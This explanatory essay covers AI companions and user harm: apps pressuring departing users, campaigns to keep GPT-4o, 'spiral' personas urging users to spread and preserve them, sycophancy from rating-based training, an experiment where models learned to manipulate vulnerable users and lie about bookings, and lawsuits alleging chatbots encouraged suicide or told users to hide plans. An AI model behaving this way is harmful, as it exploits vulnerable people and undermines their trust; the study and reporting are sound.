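A user's emotional bond with a chatbot gives whoever controls the chatbot a way to influence the user. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in short conversations on six apps, 200 per app. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", although the users were simulated.

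On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used some form of emotional pressure, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Most often, the reply suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the user was hurting the companion, hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, or described the companion physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which is marketed as a wellness service, produced no such replies.

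The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 people chat with a bot for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. After a polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. After "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" they stayed for 42 seconds. The most effective reply said the bot had one more thing to say. After that reply, people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

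Part of this effect is ordinary conversation, since "One more thing" invites the reply "What is it?" in a way that "Goodbye and take care" does not. Curiosity and anger explained why people stayed, but guilt did not, even when the message seemed designed to produce it. In a sample of those who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually needs an established relationship, which fifteen minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot doesn't provide. The experiment may therefore understate the effect of the same messages on someone who has used the app for a year.

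This is the closest thing to recruitment in the research on companions, because the chatbot asks the user to stay, which benefits a company that earns money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising. But nobody has shown that the companies designed the replies. On several of the apps, the testers talked to popular characters rather than the app's own companion, so a clingy reply may come from a clingy character. The audit also recorded only one reply to each goodbye, so it can't show whether the chatbots would change their approach when the first attempt failed, as a system trying to keep the user's attention would.

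### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine was a Google engineer whose job in 2021 and 2022 included testing LaMDA, a language model that Google had not released, for biased or hateful output. He came to believe that it was sentient and told his managers, who disagreed. In June 2022 he took the matter to *The Washington Post* and published an edited transcript of his conversations with the model. He said that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and that he had invited one to his house to talk to it. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July, saying that it had reviewed his claims and concluded they were unfounded.

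If Lemoine's account of the lawyer is accurate, LaMDA gave him some direction, since it proposed the act. But the published transcript suggests that Lemoine raised the subject of sentience himself. He told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and it agreed enthusiastically. A language model that produces plausible continuations of a conversation would tend to agree whether or not it was sentient.

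LaMDA could not contact anyone, and no public evidence suggests that it pursued its release or legal rights in conversations with other testers. Lemoine, who was also an ordained priest, said that his religious beliefs had shaped his judgement. This was not recruitment, because he acted for the model's sake on a conviction that he had helped introduce into the conversation.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

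Thousands of people campaigned to keep GPT-4o after OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI gave paying customers the old model back. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now had the warmth people valued. That share may understate demand, because only paying customers could choose GPT-4o by then.

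Small's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'* (2026) reports that the petition to save GPT-4o gathered more than 21,000 signatures, and that OpenAI was facing several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned the model. Some Chinese users wrote to Microsoft and SoftBank, which had invested in OpenAI, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*, which cites a report in *Wired*. In October 2026 a supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights as an archive, without its training data or methods, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

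In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) read 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the August protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or similar tasks. One user wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others objected mainly to losing a choice they had paid for. Demands for rights appeared in 52% of posts that used words like "forced" and 15% of the rest, but only 31 posts used such strong language.

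The movement was intense but fairly small. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, written by 6,270 accounts, or about ten posts each. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, so the exact percentages may be imprecise.

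Lai and Wu's study doesn't show whether GPT-4o recruited these people, because it used public posts, which show what users wanted but not what the model had told them in private. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its removal. That is plausible as a claim about the model's effect on users. GPT-4o could also make direct emotional appeals. When research assistants tested it for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), it claimed in one conversation to be conscious and told the user to "stay with me". But users also had ordinary reasons to protest. They had lost something they liked, its maker had taken it away at short notice, and a public protest had a fair chance of working.

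Chinese users of other companies' chatbots reacted to losing their companions in much the same way as GPT-4o's users, which suggests that a special tactic by GPT-4o isn't needed to explain the reaction. On 15 July 2026, as new national rules on human-like AI services took effect, at least two major platforms removed the companion characters that their users had created. 冷杉RECORD's feature *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer", 2026) describes users exporting years of messages, filing mass complaints and suing. Many denied any emotional dependence and said they were defending their digital property. Others did nothing. Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant, told her companion one evening to wait until she got home, and the app replied that it no longer existed. She never told anyone about the relationship, but kept rereading the old messages at night.

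Users' attachment to the model is therefore enough to explain most of the campaigning. OpenAI's training helped create that attachment, and a company can be responsible for making a product that people find hard to lose. Showing that the model recruited its users would require evidence that it was pursuing its own survival through them, which the campaign alone doesn't provide.

### The "spiral" personas

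The best candidates for recruitment by a persona come from another group of users. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) read through hundreds of Reddit accounts by hand. She found that from early April 2025, people began to report that their chatbot, nearly always GPT-4o, had "awakened". They introduced its persona on forums, usually with a long statement by the persona about its own consciousness. They stopped posting about their earlier interests, and by the summer some accounts were posting almost nothing but text the chatbot had written. Lopez calls these personas "spiral personas" because so many of them wrote obsessively about spirals and recursion.

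The users then began sharing "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", files that preserve a particular persona so that it can continue elsewhere. They also founded forums and wrote manifestos, some of them openly intended to end up in the training data of later models. Many pleaded for AI rights, and their demands were so similar that one "AI Bill of Rights" could cover most of them. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer GPT-5, and about half produced the intended kind of persona.

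In the discussion below *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez said that she had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the true number was between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands. She looked for people who posted, so her count leaves out anyone whose persona never led them to publish anything. She also had few full transcripts, so in most cases it is impossible to tell whether the user or the chatbot first suggested a project. Lopez infers that it was often the chatbot, because the users had shown no earlier interest in such things and personas often proposed moving to another company's model. In the cases where she is right, the chatbot directed the user, but whether this was also recruitment depends on whether anything was pursuing a goal.

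Lopez considers several possibilities. The personas might be something like people with understandable wishes, such as continuing to exist after a chat ends. They might be parasites that harm their users while spreading, by accident or on purpose. Or they might be a first clumsy attempt at a takeover. She thinks accidental parasitism is the most likely. She also says GPT-4o "inspired a successful campaign" for its own return, and doubts that this was luck.

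### Copying without a plan

The unplanned version works by selection. Chatbots produce widely varied text, and people copy the parts that move them. A copied paragraph is often enough to make another chatbot continue in the same character and produce more text for its own user. Some texts happen to encourage people to pass them on, and those spread furthest.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose chatbots write 1,000 mystical texts, and only 10 include a request to share them. In each round of copying, each text with the request is replaced by an average of 1.2 copies, and each text without it by 0.5. After ten rounds, there are about 62 copies with the request and only one without it. Someone searching the internet at that point could easily conclude that the personas wanted to reproduce, although no model had planned anything.

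One commenter on Lopez's post had described this kind of selection in November 2022, well before the spiral personas appeared. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of texts that spread from one language model to another, provides some experimental support. The texts shared themes of resonance, consciousness and the model as a carrier of memory, which had little to do with the message being spread. Spiral writing is full of the same themes, so they can appear without a devoted human. The similarity doesn't show that the themes cause the spreading, however, since models may just tend to write this way.

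The main objection to this account is that it ignores users' beliefs and motives. Another commenter compared it to a description of Christianity that treats the Bible as an infection and never mentions what Christians believe. On this view, the users think they have met a conscious being in distress and are trying to help it, which may be misguided but is altruism rather than infection. The commenter added that an account of copying can't predict anything until it explains why people choose to copy one text and not another. Lopez replied that the users' good motives don't make the personas any less parasitic. In her view, many users were also moved by a sense of their own importance, which the chatbot had encouraged.

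The commenter seems right that people's beliefs explain much of this behavior, but this completes the selection account more than it refutes it. If a chatbot pleads with readers and says it will die when the chat ends, they copy the plea because they believe it.

Those who suspect a plan also point out that people with very different interests posted the same material. Some were upset to find that strangers had "stolen" the insights they had reached with their chatbot. To Lopez, this suggests that the themes arose independently in each conversation and so might reveal what the model wants. But nearly all of these people were talking to the same model, trained on the same data. Similar conversations would produce similar output even if the model wanted nothing, just as thousands of requests for a bedtime story would produce many similar stories about dragons.

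Rerunning the conversations, as with Nadia's parcel, could help decide between the two. The rerun would state that a safe copy already exists, and test whether the persona still asks its user to publish a spore. Nobody can rerun public posts this way, so on present evidence these cases show that some personas directed their users and that users willingly gave a great deal of help, but recruitment is only a possibility.

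The help can be more harmful than posting manifestos. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes one user who came to believe that the AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide, and that OpenAI's employees therefore had to be killed. Another user showed the chatbot articles and friends' accounts that contradicted its claims to be sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something powerful people wanted to hide.

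## How a chatbot can strengthen a false belief

A chatbot can strengthen a false belief just by repeatedly agreeing with the user, and a long conversation can make the effect much worse.

### How training rewards agreement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT's models after they have learned from examples. OpenAI gives the model a prompt, uses reward signals to score its responses for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

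Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. The chatbot could reply that the plan has no customers, or it could call the plan bold. If slightly more people give the second reply a thumbs-up, training on those ratings makes the model slightly more likely to praise. After enough ratings, the model routinely flatters people, even though nobody intended it to.

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, among other changes, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users also reported that it supported delusions, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday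 27 April and began restoring the earlier version of the model on 28 April.

None of OpenAI's pre-release tests of the update had measured sycophancy. The company had also tried the model on a small number of users, who liked it, but that result was misleading because users' liking for agreement was part of the problem. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's own specification for its models has a section against sycophancy.

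The underlying tendency predated the update, so the rollback did not remove it. The first "spiral" personas that Lopez found date from early April, before the update, and in later tests even the original 2024 version of GPT-4o readily accepted delusional claims.

### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Training on users' ratings can also teach a model to treat some users worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people tempted by things like drugs or theft. Most of the simulated users rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement to give in. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their background details and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sound advice.

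The researchers then used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings and backfired in others. A booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings stopped lying but began talking users out of their trips. Standard sycophancy tests barely detected the therapist model's behaviour, because it treated nearly everyone well.

The experiment shows that a model can single out vulnerable people without any developer intending it. It doesn't show that any commercial chatbot has learned to do this, because the models were small and the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. In its written reasoning, the model usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. That is weak evidence of deliberate manipulation, because such reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

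### The loop in a long conversation

In another invented case, Daniel tells a chatbot that two colleagues stopped talking when he walked into the kitchen, and he wonders whether they are reading his emails. A sycophantic model replies that his instincts are sharp and that the silence fits a pattern of coordinated monitoring. Daniel hadn't mentioned a pattern or coordination, but both are now part of the text the model uses for its next reply. The next day he tells the chatbot that his computer restarted by itself. The model is now continuing a conversation about a man under surveillance, so it presents the restart as further evidence. If the chatbot has a memory, the software may also store a note that Daniel's colleagues are monitoring him, and his next conversation will start from that claim.

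This could hardly have happened with the first version of ChatGPT, which could use only about 3,000 words of a conversation at a time. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) point out in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* that some models can now use more than a million tokens (words or pieces of words). To test the effect of a long conversation history, one of the researchers chatted with ChatGPT as "Lee", a lonely man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. The researchers then gave the transcript to five other models as if each had written the chatbot's side, and added new messages from Lee.

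With no transcript, GPT-4o told Lee it had no emotions or consciousness. With all 116 turns of the transcript, it answered as "Anima", the persona in the transcript, and called itself "an emergent mind". Its average risk score, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 0.77 with no transcript to 1.50 with part of it and 2.12 with all of it.

Role-play can keep reinforcing a false belief because the model may treat as fiction what the user takes literally. Grok 4.1 Fast seemed to respond to the genre of Lee's messages, answering science fiction with more science fiction even when it had no transcript. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the written reasoning of a Qwen model. The model wrote that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that it was alive "within the narrative". A user who never agreed to a story sees the claim to be alive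 without that qualification.

The loop also lasts longer if nobody else challenges the belief. In Nicholls and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o supported hiding the simulation belief from a psychiatrist, and Grok helped Lee plan how to cut off his family. Attachment to the chatbot may also prolong the loop by taking up the user's time. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, although people who are already attached may simply write more.

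### Why repeated agreement feels like evidence

A simple calculation shows how quickly agreement can mislead someone who reasons correctly from a wrong assumption. Suppose Daniel thinks there is a 20% chance that his colleagues are monitoring him, which is odds of 1 to 4. He assumes that the chatbot judges each incident impartially, and that it would call an incident suspicious 60% of the time if they were monitoring him and 40% of the time if they weren't. Each "suspicious" therefore multiplies his odds by 60/40, or 1.5. After *n* such replies,

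odds = ¼ × 1.5ⁿ

Daniel's confidence rises from 20% to 27% after one reply, 65% after five, 94% after ten and 99% after fifteen. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not he was right, its agreement is not evidence. The correct multiplier is then 1, and his confidence should stay at 20%.

A friend who disagrees can slow this down. If Daniel gives each of the friend's objections as much weight as one reply from the chatbot, five objections lower his confidence from 99% to 94%. The friend has no such effect if Daniel has stopped seeing them or has decided that they are in on it.

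In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 exchanges at each level of sycophancy. The simulated users reasoned perfectly and began undecided between a true and a false claim. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became at least 99% sure of the false claim. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, users became this sure of the false claim more often than with an impartial chatbot.

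Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped, but it could still mislead users by choosing which truths to mention. Warning users about sycophancy also helped. Warned users soon noticed a chatbot that flattered them nearly all the time, but one that flattered them in up to half of its replies still misled some of them. The simulated users had no other source of information, so the exact rates don't carry over to real people.

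Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested whether a chatbot can strengthen a false belief in a study of 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, and a chatbot gave them more examples. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guesses "increasing by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, because it fits both the guess and the rule. Only 5.9% of those using an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who got random even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also increased people's confidence about as much as chatbots instructed to be sycophantic. A five-minute number puzzle is very different from a delusion, but a chatbot can strengthen a delusion in the same way, by offering evidence that fits what the person already believes.

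Batista and Griffiths also prove that this kind of feedback makes each ideal reasoner surer of their first guess but doesn't shift the average belief across many reasoners in any direction. A chatbot can therefore leave many people convinced of different things without promoting any of them.

### What 1.5 million conversations showed

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, describes real conversations like Daniel's. The researchers used Claude models to analyse 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. In some, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". In such cases, Claude mostly validated what users already believed and rarely invented facts, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on.

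The study counts a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values (distorted action). Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. For actions, this potential exists when the user hands the AI decisions or acts that depend on their values, such as deciding what to write to a partner.

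Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Signs that a distortion had actually occurred appeared in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Some users who sent messages Claude had written for them regretted it at once ("it wasn't me"). Most users who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret, even after ending relationships or confronting people because of it.

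These rates are rough. Many people who regret an action never return to tell the chatbot, so the true figures could be higher. But when an event is this rare, a few misclassified conversations can noticeably inflate the count. The researchers also excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so the study provides little evidence about planned violence.

The problem is hard to train away because users often like these conversations. In a separate set of conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. The exception was conversations showing that a distorted judgement or action had already occurred, probably because those users often regretted it. A developer who trained directly on these ratings would risk repeating OpenAI's mistake. Anthropic's model for predicting human preferences did better than the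 ratings, but in a test it did not reliably discourage replies with potential for distortion either.

### How models respond to delusional users

Early tests used short, invented conversations. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced a test with 16 cases of 12 turns each, and many models confirmed the delusions. Models have since differed widely in longer tests. With Lee's messages, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro averaged risk scores of 1.5 or more, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant averaged below 0.3. The two safer models responded more protectively when they had the transcript. They often admitted that earlier replies had been wrong, and used the existing relationship to steer Lee towards help.

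Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same series of scripted messages, one a day for 30 days, from a simulated user slowly becoming psychotic. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never treated the messages as possible signs of illness. Two versions of GPT-5.1 did, but never advised the user to take a break from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the alarm on day 3, which the researchers considered premature. Each model had only one conversation, and the script stayed the same even when a model gave good advice, whereas a real person might have responded to it.

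The most realistic test is *DelusionEval*, which uses real chat logs from 18 people who reported psychological harm. Moore and colleagues replayed sections of these logs to newer models and used another model to judge the replies.

| Share of replies showing the behaviour | Original chatbots | GPT-4o, rerun | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Romantic or similar bonding | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
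| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Help with self-harm or violence | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because the researchers chose these sections for their bad original replies and almost any rerun would look better than the originals. GPT-5.4 is still a large improvement on GPT-4o by that comparison. Progress elsewhere is uneven. Grok 4.20 still produced delusional content in about 70% of replies, and Claude Opus 4.7 bonded with users about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 are no longer their makers' latest models.

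Longer conversation histories made GPT-5.4 worse, whereas they had made the safer models in Lee's case more careful. Lee's transcript may have been easier to recognise as a crisis because it built up to an obvious delusion, while real logs move between topics. In one comparison, a model failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time with 350 earlier messages added, up from 30.0% without them, so short tests can miss the conversations that matter most.

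Reducing sycophancy can also make a model too discouraging. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more often dismissive or moralising. The company also found that the model can largely distinguish tests from real use. This seems to have had only a modest effect on its behaviour so far, but good test results may not carry over fully to real conversations.

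### What psychiatrists think is happening

In psychiatry, a delusion is a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality that can also include hallucinations and disordered thought. In *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, Hudon and Stip (2025) use the popular term "AI psychosis" only as a description, although it suggests a new disorder. They think chatbots may affect when a psychosis begins or what form it takes, by answering constantly and mirroring the user's feelings.

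The reported cases don't require a new diagnosis, because psychiatrists already recognise conditions that can look similar, including delusional disorder and mania. The best argument for a new diagnosis is that the cases look unusual. Nicholls and colleagues note that they mostly involve delusions, often grandiose ones, without the hallucinations or disordered thought typical of schizophrenia. They prefer the term "AI-associated delusions".

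A second view is that chatbots trigger or worsen known illnesses. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The diagnosis attributes his illness to a substance, so the chatbot is better described as worsening the illness than as causing it.

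On a third view, the chatbot only supplies new content for an illness that would have developed anyway. Patients have long built new technology into their delusions. A study from 1919 described people with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them, in one case through invisible wires attached to the bed. Unlike that machine, a chatbot replies, so it can add details to the delusion and argue against the patient's doubts.

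Case reports can't establish which view is right, because nobody knows how a patient would have fared without the chatbot. Sterna and colleagues cite evidence that an unusually high share of cases are first episodes of psychosis. That fits the idea that chatbots can trigger psychosis, but it would also fit the third view if people in the early stages of an illness turn to chatbots for an explanation. The second view seems the most plausible, since chatbots strengthened beliefs in the logs and the reported patients often had other risk factors, though some had no psychiatric history.

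Even if a person would have become ill without the chatbot, the content of the delusion can affect who gets hurt. A man who thinks he has made a breakthrough in physics may lose his savings, while one who thinks his family is plotting against him may attack them. This is why the murder-suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had confided in ChatGPT, has drawn so much attention.

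## Suicides and other harm to users

Most of the deaths that families have linked to chatbots are suicides in which the user harmed nobody else. No court has yet decided the facts of any case described here. The evidence comes mainly from legal complaints, in which a family's lawyers choose the messages to quote, and from chat logs that relatives gave to journalists. Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988, and many other countries have similar lines.

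### Encouragement within a bond

A Belgian man in his thirties died in March 2023 after talking for six weeks to Eliza, a character on the app Chai. He had become extremely anxious about climate change. His widow shared the logs with the press, and they reportedly show Eliza encouraging his belief that AI would save the planet if he gave up his life. Eliza also told him that they would live together in paradise, and asked why, if he wanted to die, he had not done it sooner.

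Nothing suggests that Eliza was pursuing a project that the man's death could have advanced, though the case looks like recruitment because he thought he was making a bargain with an AI. A character that plays along with a story about saving the world may also accept a sacrifice in it, and the man took the story literally. Chai's founder acknowledged the case and said the company was working on safety, including "helpful text" that would appear below unsafe topics. That text may help some people, but it does not change the character's reply.

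Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024. He had become deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen, from *Game of Thrones*. On his last night he asked, "What if I told you I could come home to you right now?" The chatbot replied, "Please do, my sweet king." His mother, Megan Garcia, told a US Senate subcommittee that chatbots on the platform had manipulated him for months, and that his "companion" presented itself as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025).

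Neither message mentions death. A model playing a lover would naturally say yes to an offer to come home, and it may have been continuing the romance while Sewell meant something else. However, Garcia says Sewell had already told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts, and that it never told him it wasn't human or that he should talk to a person. Anyone who remembered those earlier messages would have noticed that coming home could also mean dying.

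Garcia's lawyers have read the other messages Sewell wrote in his final minutes, but she had not when she testified, because Character.AI claimed them as trade secrets. The company also argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, settled her lawsuit in January 2026, according to NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly"*, a syndicated news report. No trial in her case will therefore establish what else the logs contain. Google denies any role in developing Character.AI's products.

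The family of Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old accountant from Alabama, sued OpenAI in California in June 2026. The case became public in July, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide of Woman*. Madison started using ChatGPT in December 2024 for emails and expenses, and died six months later. Her family says the chatbot offered her a mission and a life after death. They blame GPT-4o, the model behind many of the "spiral" personas.

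According to the family, the chatbot called itself "Virehn", told Madison she was prophetic and not delusional, and drafted religious texts about death and sacrifice. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Believed It Kept Woman's Soul Before Tragic Death, Lawsuit Claims* quotes their allegation that the chatbot promised her soul would be "eternally saved within its system" and that she would return. On the day she died, she allegedly asked the chatbot whether she could go ahead, and it told her she had permission.

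A few quotations can't show who first proposed the death, which determines whether this was direction or an extreme kind of encouragement. Slovenske novice's *Pretresljiva smrt 29-letnice*, relying on a British newspaper's account, reports that Madison had also been in hospital after an earlier suicide attempt. Her family treats the attempt as a warning that the chatbot ignored, while OpenAI could cite it as evidence of an illness with other causes. The company expressed sympathy and said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or psychiatric care, but it disputes the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Told Woman She Had to Die*.

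### Information and validation

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, and their lawyers at Edelson PC say in the *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT went from homework helper to his closest confidant within months. They say his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

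The quoted messages combine information with encouragement. When Adam said that thinking about suicide calmed him, ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". According to the complaint, it began answering his questions about methods in January. Five days before he died, it told him that he did not owe his parents his survival and offered to draft a note to them. On his last night, it answered a technical question about his preparations.

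In the most troubling exchange, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." ChatGPT was directing Adam here, and sycophancy alone doesn't explain it, because agreeing with him would have meant telling him to let his family find out. The reply fits better with the role ChatGPT had taken on as the one friend who really knew him. It had earlier told him that his brother knew only the version of him that he let people see, and continued, "But me? I've seen it all."

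OpenAI answered in court in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that the full chats show ChatGPT had not caused his death. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT about having recurring suicidal thoughts years before he first used it, had found information about suicide elsewhere, and had broken the company's terms of use.

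Claims Journal (2025) reports that OpenAI also pointed to messages in which Adam said he had repeatedly reached out to people and they had ignored him. If he was right, ChatGPT was not the only reason he felt alone. But the messages also suggest he still wanted somebody to intervene, which makes the advice to hide his plan look worse.

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family had quoted "selective portions" of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed. The full logs would be much better evidence than either side's selection.

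OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals and the family's account could both be accurate, since 100 messages would be about a third of one day's chats at the rate the lawyers give for April. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports the family's claim that ChatGPT mentioned suicide over 1,200 times, about six times as often as Adam did. That count has a similar weakness, because it would include any messages urging him to call a suicide hotline.

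A chatbot can also undermine a referral in its next message. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old Canadian, died in 2025, and her mother sued OpenAI in June 2026. According to KSL's *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, the mother alleges that ChatGPT suggested a crisis line, that Alice said crisis lines were unhelpful, and that ChatGPT then echoed her. A count like OpenAI's would include this as a referral to help. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to guide distressed people towards real-world support.

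Adam's parents trace the chatbot's behaviour to OpenAI's instructions for its models. Their lawyers say that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI allegedly told it instead to give users space "to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, the company allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and only asked the model to take extra care. The lawyers link this change to Adam's increased use of ChatGPT. The timing fits, but his use might have increased anyway as his condition worsened.

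A flat refusal can leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to, which is a reasonable argument for dropping such refusals. But a model that keeps talking has to respond well for months, and OpenAI acknowledged after the lawsuit that its safeguards can weaken over long exchanges. The family also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring systems repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and that nobody acted on the warnings.

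The main allegation in Zane Shamblin's case is that ChatGPT validated his decision to end his life. Shamblin, a 23-year-old who had just finished a master's degree in Texas, died in July 2025. Morgan & Morgan's *When AI Conversations Turn Deadly*, a law firm's account of the suit, says he was talking to ChatGPT in the hours before his death, when he had already made his preparations. According to his family, ChatGPT wrote, "you're not rushing, you're just ready," about two hours before he died. That November, OpenAI said it was reviewing new legal filings but did not discuss his case specifically.

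ChatGPT may have influenced Shamblin even if it told him nothing he needed to know. A defender of the chatbot could argue that he had already decided, but a person who talks for hours before acting may still be undecided, and telling him that he is ready could then make a difference.

### A case that an adult discovered

The parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina, called Emma Doe in the court papers, sued Google on 4 November 2026. Emma, who survived, had used Google's Gemini model on a Chromebook from her school, starting with ordinary questions in late September 2025. The school had blocked the separate Gemini chatbot, but she could still reach the model through AI Mode, a feature of Google Search, according to NDTV's *13-Year-Old Used School Laptop To Plan Suicide With Google Gemini, Lawsuit Claims*.

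By December the teenager was writing to Gemini about anxiety and depression. Her parents allege that over thousands of messages Gemini convinced her that she had severe psychological disorders, helped her write a eulogy for her own funeral, and took part in chats about a suicide note. The Straits Times' *US parents sue Google after their teen daughter discussed suicidal thoughts* reports their claim that it also coached her to hide her self-harm from family and friends. Google said it was reviewing the claims and that its AI search features show the same crisis-line information as ordinary search.

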